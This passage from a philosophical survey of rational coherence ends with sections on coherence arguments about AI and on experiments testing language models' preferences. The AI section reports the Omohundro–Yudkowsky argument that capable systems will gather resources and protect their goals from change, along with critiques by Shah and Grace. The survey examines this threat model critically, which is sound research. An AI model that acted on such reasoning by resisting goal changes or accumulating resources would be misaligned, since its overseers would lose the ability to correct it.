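Broome answers that even available reasons can depend on the outside world. Suppose you are hunting a murderer and see someone disappear behind a tree. That fact is a reason to believe that the murderer is there. In another version, you have an illusion and nobody disappears. Your mind may be the same in both versions, but in the second there is no such fact to be a reason. Kiesewetter suggests that how things seem to you is then an equally strong reason. Broome disagrees and extends the example. Suppose you also have a fairly reliable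 report that the murderer is in a distant city, and you know that nobody else is nearby. If you know that someone disappeared behind the tree, it must have been the murderer, despite the report, but if it only seemed so, the report is a good reason for doubt.

Kiesewetter could insist that you should be equally doubtful in both versions, since you can't tell them apart. But then the appearance alone would determine what you should believe. He could also appeal to Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is a state of mind, which would mean that your mind differs between the two versions. Broome finds this view unappealing but does not refute it.

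Lord instead denies the first premise. In one example, you intend to drink a glass of liquid, and a card on the counter, which you haven't read, states whether it is gin or petrol. Lord holds that if it is petrol, you are irrational, because you are in a position to know a decisive reason not to drink it. Broome replies that if it is irrational to ignore the card, it is just as irrational when the glass contains gin.

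Broome's most persuasive case concerns action. Suppose you ought to insure your house, so you complete the form and pay the premium. Under the small print, the policy covers only houses with roofs of slate, tile or metal, and yours is cedar. There is never a fire, so you never learn that the house is uninsured. You have not done what you ought to have done, yet your mind is exactly as it would be if you had. This shows that rationality is not the same as doing everything one ought to do. But someone could still hold that rationality consists in having the *attitudes* that one's available reasons support. You had good reason to intend to insure the house and to believe that you had succeeded.

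### Incoherence as a guaranteed failure

Kolodny, Kiesewetter and Lord use this narrower idea to explain incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, in which attitudes are incoherent when, whatever the person's situation, their reasons fail to support at least one of them. For example, no evidence could sufficiently support both of Linda's beliefs about whether she is a bank teller, so we can tell that she has made a mistake without knowing which belief is wrong. The man who bets his savings on a horse has also made a mistake, but we can't tell this from the pattern of his attitudes.

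If this view is right, nobody needs a separate reason to be coherent. The view also avoids bootstrapping. Ava's belief that she ought to extinguish human life gives her no reason to intend to do so, because her mistake is the belief itself.

One could defend the view by going through the coherence requirements one at a time. Kiesewetter spends two chapters of a book on four of them. Daoust counts at least 25 in the literature and points out that the list may grow, for example if philosophers accept that intentions come in degrees. Showing that the view holds for a few requirements is therefore weak evidence that it holds for all of them.

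A harder problem is that a person's reasons can permit each of several attitudes that don't fit together. The woman who intends to go to the supermarket, but not to cycle there, is one example. Julia Staffel gives a similar case in which the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in rain, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in no rain. Someone could then have a credence of 0.61 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. The evidence permits each credence, but they add up to 1.01.

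Defenders of the reduction have several replies:

- Kolodny and Lord can repeat their suggestion that intending to go changes the woman's reasons. Lord says something similar about credences.
- Kiesewetter argues that people have reason not to keep intentions they won't carry out, because doing so makes them liable to waste resources.
- One could deny that the evidence ever permits more than one credence, or say that vague evidence supports a range of values and not any single number.

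The last reply may deal with the credences, but not with the supermarket case, since people's reasons leave them free to choose between many errands. Kiesewetter's reply applies there, but the risk of waste varies. If the woman has nothing else to do and makes no preparations, it is hard to see what she would waste by keeping her intention for another minute. Yet she seems just as incoherent as someone who has already paid for a delivery slot.

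The problem is worse for preferences. If Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam are all worth visiting and none is clearly best, the traveller's reasons may permit her to prefer any one of them to any other, and so permit each preference in her cycle. Humeans think that no preference is unreasonable by itself, so they can hardly explain what is wrong with the cycle by saying that one of the three preferences must be unreasonable.

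Some philosophers, including Michael Smith and Julia Markovits, attempt the opposite reduction. On their view, roughly, people have a reason to do whatever they would be motivated to do if their attitudes were coherent. But there is usually more than one way to become coherent. Ava could give up her belief or form the terrible intention, so this account doesn't clearly determine what she has reason to do.

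### Pressure in degrees

Fogal proposed in 2020 explaining coherence by how attitudes press on one another instead of by general requirements. Like reasons, this pressure varies in strength, and whether an attitude is structurally rational depends on the overall pressure for or against it. For example, Tom's beliefs that he is Superman and that Superman can fly press him to believe that he can fly, while his belief that he fell each time he tried presses him not to believe it.

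This approach can handle exceptions that are a problem for strict requirements. In the preface paradox, the author's belief in each of her claims puts slight pressure on her to believe that the book contains no mistakes. But her beliefs about how often careful authors make mistakes may put stronger pressure on her to believe that it contains at least one. She can then believe that there is a mistake somewhere without being irrational overall.

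Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, develop the idea that attitudes can support or oppose each other. They begin by comparing three groups of attitudes:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| The attitudes fit together | Intending to go for a run, believing that this requires getting out of bed, and intending to get out of bed |
| They clash | The same intention to run and the same belief, with an intention *not* to get out of bed |
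| They do neither | Intending to go for a run, believing that making dinner requires buying pasta, and intending to call one's mother |

Only the second group violates a ban on clashing combinations, so the ban does not distinguish the first group from the third. Fogal and Risberg think coherence is more than the absence of a clash, just as pleasure is more than the absence of pain. In the first group, the intention to run and the belief about getting out of bed support the intention to get out of bed.

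Like a narrow-scope requirement, support of this kind favours one particular attitude. But it does not lead to bootstrapping, because support from an attitude is not a reason. Ava's belief supports forming her terrible intention without giving her any reason to form it. Fogal and Risberg hold that a set of attitudes can be incoherent without there being any reason not to have them. They suggest that coherence may still matter, since it is doubtful that reasons can explain everything that matters.

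### Why be coherent?

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Kolodny asked what reason people have to satisfy coherence requirements. Incoherent people are often less likely to do what they should, which suggests a reason to be coherent, but *The Normativity of Rationality* points out that this need not be true in any particular case. The distracted murderer who has not prepared the poison would become coherent by preparing it, but he would not be doing anything he should do, and his incoherence may save the victim's life.

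Another answer is that nobody could be an agent without being coherent. Christine Korsgaard has defended a view of this kind. But an employee who believes she ought to report a fault and doesn't intend to is still an agent. One could say instead that an agent must be *disposed* to be coherent, since a creature whose attitudes never fitted together might not have beliefs or intentions at all. Kolodny doubts that even this disposition is necessary. If it is, we have only a reason to have the disposition, not a reason to be coherent on every occasion. Similarly, a habit of checking that the door is locked may be worth having, although there is no point in checking a door that one has just watched someone lock.

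Bratman argues that we have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself. This argument works best for intentions. A man who intends to catch a flight, but not to take any transport to the airport, is not really directing what he does. The argument is less convincing for beliefs, since someone with inconsistent opinions about Roman history can still run their own life. It is also doubtful that everyone always has reason to govern themselves, since it might be better if a murderer were too disorganised to direct his own conduct. Bratman could reply that even the murderer has *some* reason to govern himself, which other reasons outweigh. But he would then have to explain why failing to act on such a weak reason is always irrational.

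Ralph Wedgwood argues that coherence helps people choose what is really worth choosing, and Carl Mildenberger argues that it lets other people interpret them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has yet shown that this type of argument for being coherent avoids two objections: that coherence does not always promote the proposed good, and that people do not always have reason to pursue that good.

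Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood think Kolodny is looking for the wrong sort of answer. They compare his question with "Why be moral?" H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that it is a mistake to try to justify morality by appealing to something else, such as self-interest. Similarly, perhaps the reason to avoid incoherent attitudes is simply that they are incoherent.

The comparison is not very close. If someone asks why they should send a friend a postcard, we can give an ordinary moral reason, that they promised to. It is hard to think of a similar reason to give the traveller against her cyclic preferences. Kolodny also finds it outlandish to claim that "psychic tidiness" is worth having for its own sake, as pleasure, friendship and knowledge are.

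Kolodny has a further objection to every answer so far. People deciding what to believe think about the evidence, and a traveller deciding whether she would rather go to Cardiff or Amsterdam thinks about the cities. The fact that a preference for Cardiff would fit her other preferences doesn't make Cardiff any better. Philosophers call such a consideration a reason of the "wrong kind", like a bribe to believe that the earth is flat. Even those who accept that such reasons exist usually think they don't affect whether a belief or preference is rational.

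Kolodny thinks there may be no reason to be coherent, though it will always seem to an incoherent person that there is. The employee already believes that she has conclusive reason to report the fault. When we tell her she ought to intend to report it, we are only reminding her of what follows from her own opinion. This view explains akrasia well, but it explains the traveller's case much less well, because she need not have any beliefs about which preferences she ought to have. It also fails to explain why other people, who may think that the employee has no reason to report anything, still criticise her for being irrational.

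### Losses as reasons

Money pumps may seem to offer an easier answer, because there is clearly reason to avoid wasting money. If the traveller expects to meet a persistent dealer who will exploit her preferences, she has an ordinary practical reason to prevent this.

But the strength of this reason depends on her circumstances. Suppose she would lose $20 to the dealer if she met him, and the chance of meeting him is 1 in 1,000. Her expected loss is 2 cents. If it would take her an afternoon to sort out her preferences, she would do better to leave them as they are.

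The same sort of reason can also favour incoherence. If a psychologist offers her $100 to keep her cyclic preferences for a week so that he can study them, she has more reason to keep them than to give them up. Even where she is likely to lose money, she could avoid the loss without becoming coherent, either by no longer trading tickets or by asking a friend to trade them for her.

So the likely cost of incoherence is a reason to be coherent, but it can't explain why coherence would be required of everyone at all times. It also seems to be the wrong kind of reason, because the dealer makes it expensive for her to prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff without affecting which city is more desirable.

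Accuracy arguments do better, because they appeal to something beliefs are supposed to achieve. If a person's credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6, she could have other credences that are closer to the truth whether or not it rains. This is true whether or not she meets a bookmaker or is offered a bribe. But the argument applies only to credences. It also compares incoherent credences with coherent ones, whereas most people can only become somewhat less incoherent.

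### Limited agents

Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency. Suppose a person's beliefs are built out of 300 simple claims, each either true or false. A table listing every combination would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. There are faster methods, but some inconsistencies can be found only through a long and difficult proof, and it seems harsh to call someone irrational for missing one of these.

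One solution is that inconsistent beliefs are irrational only if the person recognises the inconsistency. This excuses people who fail to find the proof. But it may excuse too much, because it also excuses someone who never notices an obvious contradiction.

A requirement to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs also needs a limit. If it is raining, then it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, it is raining or the moon is made of butter, and so on without end. Gilbert Harman argued that people should not clutter their minds with such trivia. Broome therefore limits the requirement to consequences that the person cares about, and others limit it to those the person is attending to. Neither restriction removes the preface paradox, since the author may care whether her book contains mistakes and be thinking about this as she writes the preface.

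People also need time to adjust, and no single grace period would suit everyone. A few seconds may be too long for a pilot who has just learned that an engine has failed, while someone rethinking their retirement may reasonably need weeks. If we instead count such delays as blameless incoherence, people routinely fall short of the ideal of perfect coherence, and we need to know whether they have any reason to get closer to it.

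### Moving closer to the ideal

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel argues that limited agents have reason to become less incoherent even if they can't be fully coherent. Credences are more incoherent the further they are from the nearest coherent ones. She argues that a person who moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences becomes more accurate, and less exposed to sure loss, with every step. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel show that some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, but others can fail to.

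In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek tests Staffel's proposal on Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. A bookmaker could buy a $1 bet on each result from him for $0.20. Joshua would receive $0.40 and have to pay out $1, so he would lose $0.60 however the coin landed. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the sum of his squared errors for several pairs of credences. The last column gives the average error if the coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads.

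| Heads | Tails | Sure loss | Error if heads | Error if tails | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | $0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $0.30 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | $0.30 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | $0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If Joshua knows nothing about the coin, Staffel's advice is sensible. Moving halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 halves his sure loss and reduces his error from 0.68 to 0.545 however the coin lands, so he benefits even if he never becomes fully coherent.

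Now suppose he knows that the chance of heads is 20 per cent. His credence in heads is already right, so only his credence in tails needs to change. If he moves halfway to credences of 0.2 and 0.8, his expected error falls to 0.41, which is lower than if he moved all the way to 0.5 and 0.5. His error will rise from 0.68 to 0.89 if the coin lands heads, but he knows that heads is unlikely, so it would be foolish to insist on a step that is guaranteed to reduce his error.

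The direct route can also lead him to make worse decisions. Suppose he has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

If he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, and treats the chance of tails as 0.8, he compares

F: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8
G: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6

and correctly chooses G. Once his credence in heads rises above 1/3, he will choose F. At 0.5, for example, he values F at 3.5 and G at 2.5. He is now perfectly coherent and safe from bookmakers, but his choice has an expected utility of 3.8 instead of 4.6.

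If he relies on his credence in tails, which is 0.2, he treats the chance of heads as 0.8 and wrongly chooses F. Moving to a credence of 0.5 in each outcome doesn't correct this mistake, because he will choose G only when his credence in tails is above 2/3. If he moves towards 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, he will eventually pass that point, and his credence in heads will still lead him to choose correctly throughout.

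Konek concludes that exposure to sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. For example, credences of 0.2 and 0.794 in the two outcomes of a coin toss expose an agent to a sure loss of $0.006, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 expose the agent to none. Yet for any choice between two bets on this coin, the first pair can be expected to guide the agent at least as well as the second, and sometimes better. Perfect coherence doesn't make someone worth consulting, since a conspiracy theorist can be as coherent as an excellent forecaster.

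This doesn't defeat Staffel's general strategy. Konek suggests instead measuring how far a person's choices fall short of the best available, on average over the decisions they might face. On this measure too, any incoherent person could do better whatever happens. For a claim and its negation, Konek proves that some small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and decisions, if the measures of the two are similar enough. Otherwise, a step that is sure to improve one may not be sure to improve the other. Staffel doesn't offer the direct route as general advice either, and allows that a person's mental effort may be better spent on something other than coherence.

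It is also hard to stay close to the ideal while learning. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that updating by Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising credences in response to evidence, can make an incoherent person more incoherent. Suppose a patient has a credence of 0.02 that she has a disease and 0.90 that she doesn't, which add up to 0.92. A positive test result is ten times as likely if she has the disease, and a negative one ten times as likely if she doesn't. She applies the rule to each credence separately, treating the chance of the opposite as 1 minus that credence. After a positive result, the credences become

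0.02 × 10 / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.17
0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 10) ≈ 0.47

and add up to only 0.64. After a negative result they would be about 0.002 and 0.989, which add up to 0.991. She follows the same rule in both cases, and it depends on the result whether she ends up closer to coherence or much further away.

Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, likewise finds that people who are not ideally rational do not always get the best results by forming credences as ideal agents would. The same is true of decisions. Perfect maximisers of expected utility always welcome free evidence, but a patient who knows that a false alarm would panic her into an unnecessary operation may be wise to turn down a free test.

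## Coherence arguments about artificial agents

Several writers on AI safety expect very capable AI systems to be less limited than people, and so to seem coherent at least to human observers. Their argument goes back to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. They are predicting how these systems will behave, not making a claim about what rationality requires of them.

### From avoiding losses to pursuing goals

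The argument has two steps, each with its own premises:

1. Capable AI systems will avoid dominated strategies.
2. We can represent any agent that avoids dominated strategies as maximising expected utility.
3. So we will be able to represent capable AI systems as maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that we can represent in this way pursue goals in ways that cause concern, for example by gathering resources and protecting their goals from change.
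5. So capable AI systems will pursue goals in these ways.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, motivates the second premise with examples. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She gave 4 apples for each orange but accepted fewer when she traded oranges away, and no consistent exchange rate between the fruits would explain this.

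Another example concerns Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child but refuses to buy a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by spending the money differently. If no reallocation would save more lives, his decisions will fit some consistent price per life, setting aside complications with options too large for his budget. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert need not have any price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, his behaviour fits a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well.

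Both examples assume that we already know what the agent wants. Alice has wasted something only if she wants apples, and Robert only if he wants to save lives.

### Will capable systems avoid exploitation?

Thornley found that none of the theorems usually cited for the second premise establishes it, and agents with incomplete preferences seem able to avoid dominated strategies. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds another gap, concerning the continuity axiom. Gustafsson's argument for that axiom is only "almost" a money pump, as the example of the cautious traveller shows.

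This traveller prefers Bangkok to any ticket with some chance of Amsterdam. Suppose she also prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, even if Cardiff costs her a penny more. If her ticket will almost certainly take her to Cardiff but might take her to Amsterdam, she will pay a penny to be sure of Cardiff, even if the chance of Amsterdam is one in a billion. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because without the payment she might have ended up in Amsterdam. An AI system with preferences like hers could therefore violate continuity without being exploitable. One could add a premise that capable systems will also avoid payments of this kind, but Bales doubts that they necessarily will.

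The argument for the first premise is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and an exploitable system is less competent. This is plausible for losses that a system actually incurs, but less plausible for every loss that someone could in principle arrange. For example, nobody exploits the cyclic traveller on her island, so a developer who measured her success there would find nothing to correct.

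Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But if a very powerful system goes in circles because avoiding them would be too hard to compute, humans probably won't notice the circles either, so it may make sense for us to treat the system as coherent. A system might also leave a flaw alone because correcting it would use more resources than it saved. This version of the premise is easier to believe, but it is about how the system looks to us, and another AI system might still find the flaw and exploit it.

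Bales takes the conclusion to mean only that a system will behave as if it maximised expected utility, whatever calculations it does internally. The argument then also needs the premise that knowing this helps us predict what the system will do.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah denies that it helps much. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, considers a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose we know its whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the world. We can then define a utility function over histories and actions:

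U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses action a after history h
U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

Over ten steps, the robot scores 10, and a policy that departs from the robot's at any step scores less. So the robot maximises utility. The same construction works for a system that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet, and for one whose actions someone chose at random in advance. None of these systems seems to be pursuing a goal, so step 4 of the argument fails.

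The axioms don't help here, because most of them concern gambles. If every action has a known result, they require only that preferences be transitive, and we can always meet that requirement by ranking the history the robot produced above all the others. This takes Herb's redescription of his shares to the extreme. No option ever comes up twice, so no sequence of choices can form a cycle.

Shah responds to the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by saying that it might contain an excellent model of the world, and information about how to bring about many outcomes, without using any of it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from coherence.

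The objection also affects the common worry that maximising a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. Maximising this function would not be a catastrophe. The worry applies to systems with slightly wrong *goals*. Shah points out that Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems starts from the assumption that an AI system has goals it tries to accomplish.

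Defenders can supply the missing premise from facts about training. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves, training will tend to remove habits of going round in circles, including any that we could describe as a preference for circular histories. Developers already train some language models by rewarding correct solutions to problems. This is a good reason to expect some systems to pursue goals, and Shah's objection does not defeat it. But the argument now depends on the claim that training makes systems care about outcomes. Coherence only describes how a system that already cares about outcomes would pursue them efficiently.

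### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a larger role for coherence. She accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Coherence considerations therefore never make a behaviour impossible, but they could still make it much less likely.

Her main point is that coherence concerns a combination of behaviour and internal states. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership with morning classes, and later saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and has lost the mornings. The program has a reason to change if its actions really come from preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and it weights these preferences differently in different comparisons.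 This holds whatever utility function an observer could invent for it, including one on which it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily spending time together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but only the second couple have a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

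She describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. The system might revise its own preferences, its makers might revise them, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. The makers can have reason to revise its preferences even when the system is coherent. If a system values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days, it has no obvious reason to change itself, because it may just care about Tuesdays. But its owner, who has refused to pay $13 for a red ball, will be annoyed that it paid $15 on a Tuesday.

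It is harder to show that these changes lead towards goals, because incoherence alone doesn't determine which preference a system will give up. Grace hypothesises that systems usually end up close to where they began, but with less conflict. A system that values a red ball inconsistently, at anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, will probably come to value it at about 12. It is unlikely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin, or to twitch in one exact pattern. Since it no longer wastes balls by trading back and forth, it will get more of what it already wanted.

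This argument is better than the original because it doesn't depend on representing behaviour, and it is also more modest. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. She leaves open whether an incoherent system should want to change by its own standards. If a system has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, it isn't obvious that the argument applies to it.

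### Testing language models

Experiments on language models could help settle whether AI systems have anything like preferences. Researchers can test for coherence by checking whether a model's choices fit a single utility function, as Robert's choices fit a price, or whether its stated probabilities, the utilities involved and its choices fit one another. The second kind is closer to coherence among attitudes. But in both cases researchers observe outputs, or the numbers that directly produce them, and they need a further argument to conclude that a model believes or prefers anything.

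Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. The fit was better for larger models, and they concluded that value systems emerge in AI. A good fit is informative despite Shah's objection, because the method gives each outcome the same utility in every pair where it appears, so the answers could have failed to fit. It establishes a regularity in the answers, which would be better evidence of preferences if it survived changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options.

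### The expected-utility axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. They used a separate procedure for each:

- Completeness: they asked each question twice with the options in a different order, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or if its choice changed with the order.
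- Transitivity: they asked about every pair among three options and looked for cycles. One set compared a lie that saves a life with two ways of letting someone die, by telling the truth and by staying silent.
- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. A model passed if it switched between the two only once.
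- Independence: they checked whether mixing two gambles with the same third gamble reversed a choice.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without such reasoning are a poor basis for studies that assume stable preferences.

In the continuity and independence tests, however, the model was instructed to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction should switch to the gamble when the chance of $30 rises above 50 per cent, because the gamble is then worth more than $20 on average. It can pass by doing arithmetic, without having any preference of its own about money. These two tests show that a model can apply a stated goal consistently. The instructions in the other two tests did not always include a goal, so those tests come closer to testing preferences.

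Even there, the answer may not express a preference. In one example, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. Its written reasoning included the statement that an AI has no personal preferences and, after going back and forth, ended with the conclusion that it should reply "Indifferent", but its answer was $30. An experimenter who recorded only the answer would count it as a sensible preference for more money.

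Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls and an urn with unknown proportions. Most models nearly always chose the urn with known proportions. The Olmo3 model without reasoning seemed indifferent between the two, but its choices largely followed the order of the options.

The researchers also tried to induce emotions, either by telling a model to pretend to feel one or by altering its internal activations. Both methods slightly reduced compliance with the axioms. When they told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Because the prompt asked the model to pretend, its preferences may not have changed. But its usual answers, which tend to maximise expected winnings, may also come from playing a role, that of a sensible decision-maker, rather than from a preference.

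### Preferences among investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied what models choose without being told what to maximise. They asked twelve models to pick between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers could read the internal scores that determine each letter's probability. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly relied on repeated answers.

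They first prove that a language model's rule for choosing its next word has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which an agent adds random noise to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Because this is true of every language model that uses the rule, on every prompt, it is by itself no more informative than the twitching robot's utility function. The consistency of the scores from one question to the next is informative, and the researchers measured it on scales from 0 to 1.

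All twelve models scored 1 on two of the tests. They favoured portfolios with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices changed direction somewhere along a gradual path from a worse portfolio to a better one. Other results varied much more, as these six models illustrate:

| Model | Transitivity | Treating identical options alike | Ignoring a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
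| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

In the test with identical options, A and B were the same portfolio, so a score of 1 means the model gave each letter the same probability. A split of 58 to 42 would score 0.84, and a score near 0 means the model almost always gave the same letter. In the last test, the researchers added a portfolio worse than both of the original ones and checked whether the odds between the original two changed. Gemma scored 0.122, as it would if the odds changed by a factor of about 15. This test differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles.

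Buchanan and Foster also report a score for "completeness", but it measures whether the model replied with one of the permitted letters. The collector would get full marks if she obeyed an instruction to name either the egg or the album. So a model with gaps in its preferences could still score highly.

The high transitivity scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers removed the effect of position by asking each question again with the labels swapped and averaging the results. This is a sensible way to look for an underlying ranking, but a dealer would face the model's actual answers, which can depend on which option comes first when the two are nearly equal. If a model favours the first option strongly enough, a dealer could list a slightly worse portfolio first and get the model to accept it.

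The choices do show a consistent attitude to risk. The researchers fitted the formula

U = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimates of β were positive for every model and ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose that a safe portfolio has an expected return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one has 10 and 30. With β = 0.003, the utilities are about 4.6 for the safe portfolio and 7 for the risky one. With β = 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1. Someone who left the decision to a model could therefore get a different investment depending on which company made it.

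Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two target values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one more risk-averse, and its choices closely matched both. This is Grace's second route, in which makers revise a system's preferences to suit their own. It also fits the idea that coherence leaves open what an agent values, since the same model could learn either attitude to risk.

The study supports the claim that these models have fairly stable broad preferences, in the sense of dispositions to choose, at least between clearly different investments. It is weaker evidence that the models judge one portfolio to be more desirable than another, because such a judgement shouldn't become much stronger or weaker when a third, plainly worse portfolio is added.

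### Training models to act on their own probabilities

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit their own stated probabilities. They used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and 200 cases from 20 datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance and education. For each case, they asked a model five times how likely some event was and averaged the answers. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence, told it how bad each of two possible mistakes would be, and asked for a probability and a decision.

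In one case, a student may drop out. Giving unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000. Suppose the model puts the chance of dropping out at 30 per cent. The expected costs are

Support: 0.7 × 100 = 70
No support: 0.3 × 1,000 = 300

so the model should offer support. It should do so whenever its probability is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent.

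A model can go wrong by changing its probability when only the costs have changed, or by choosing an action that doesn't fit the probability it has just stated. Before training, the models did both. When they gave short answers without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions conflicted with their stated probabilities, and larger models did little better. Adding the costs also moved their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond what random variation would explain.

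The researchers then trained each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the decision that minimised expected cost given those probabilities. They did not use what actually happened to the students or patients, so the training aimed at coherence. A model with badly mistaken probabilities would learn to act on them.

A model could also resolve a conflict between its probability and its decision by changing the probability. The researchers chose in advance to rule this out by correcting only the decision. That was sensible, since costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out.

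To see how well the lesson transferred, Yamin and colleagues kept five subject areas out of the training altogether. They also held back some of the eight ways of describing the decision, which included insurance, betting and trading. The results for models trained to give short answers were:

| | New subject areas | New kinds of description |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that conflict with the stated probability | Within 3 percentage points of familiar areas for five models, and lower for the sixth | 16 to 43 per cent when the whole class of description was new |
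| Shift in probability when costs appear | Two to three times as large as in familiar areas | At most 0.02 larger |

Even the worst of these results was better than the same model's short answers before training. Training models to write out the calculation worked even better on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. But on entirely new classes of description, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were only asked to reason step by step. So the training improved coherence in many new situations, but some models seem to have learned particular formats better than the general rule.

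This experiment comes closest of all these to testing coherence among attitudes. If a model gives the same probability in separate conversations, and its decisions depend on that probability in the right way, then the probability plays part of the role that a credence plays in a person. But the prompt supplied the utilities, so the model was applying someone else's preferences, which it could do perfectly without wanting students to stay in school.

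The experiment also gives only limited support to the prediction that capable systems will become coherent. The models were small, and their coherence improved because people deliberately trained them for it. But the experiment shows that developers who want this kind of coherence can produce a good deal of it with fairly modest resources.

In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both of the costs with irrelevant sentences. A model was supposed to state its probability, identify what was missing and decline to decide. Untrained models giving short answers correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, the figure was 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 per cent for the others. Tak and colleagues, by contrast, counted an answer of "incomparable" as a violation of completeness. An agent that maximises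 expected utility would always have a ranking, since it could estimate the missing cost and act on the estimate. But if the model can ask the user for the missing cost, declining to choose is probably more useful than guessing what the user cares about.
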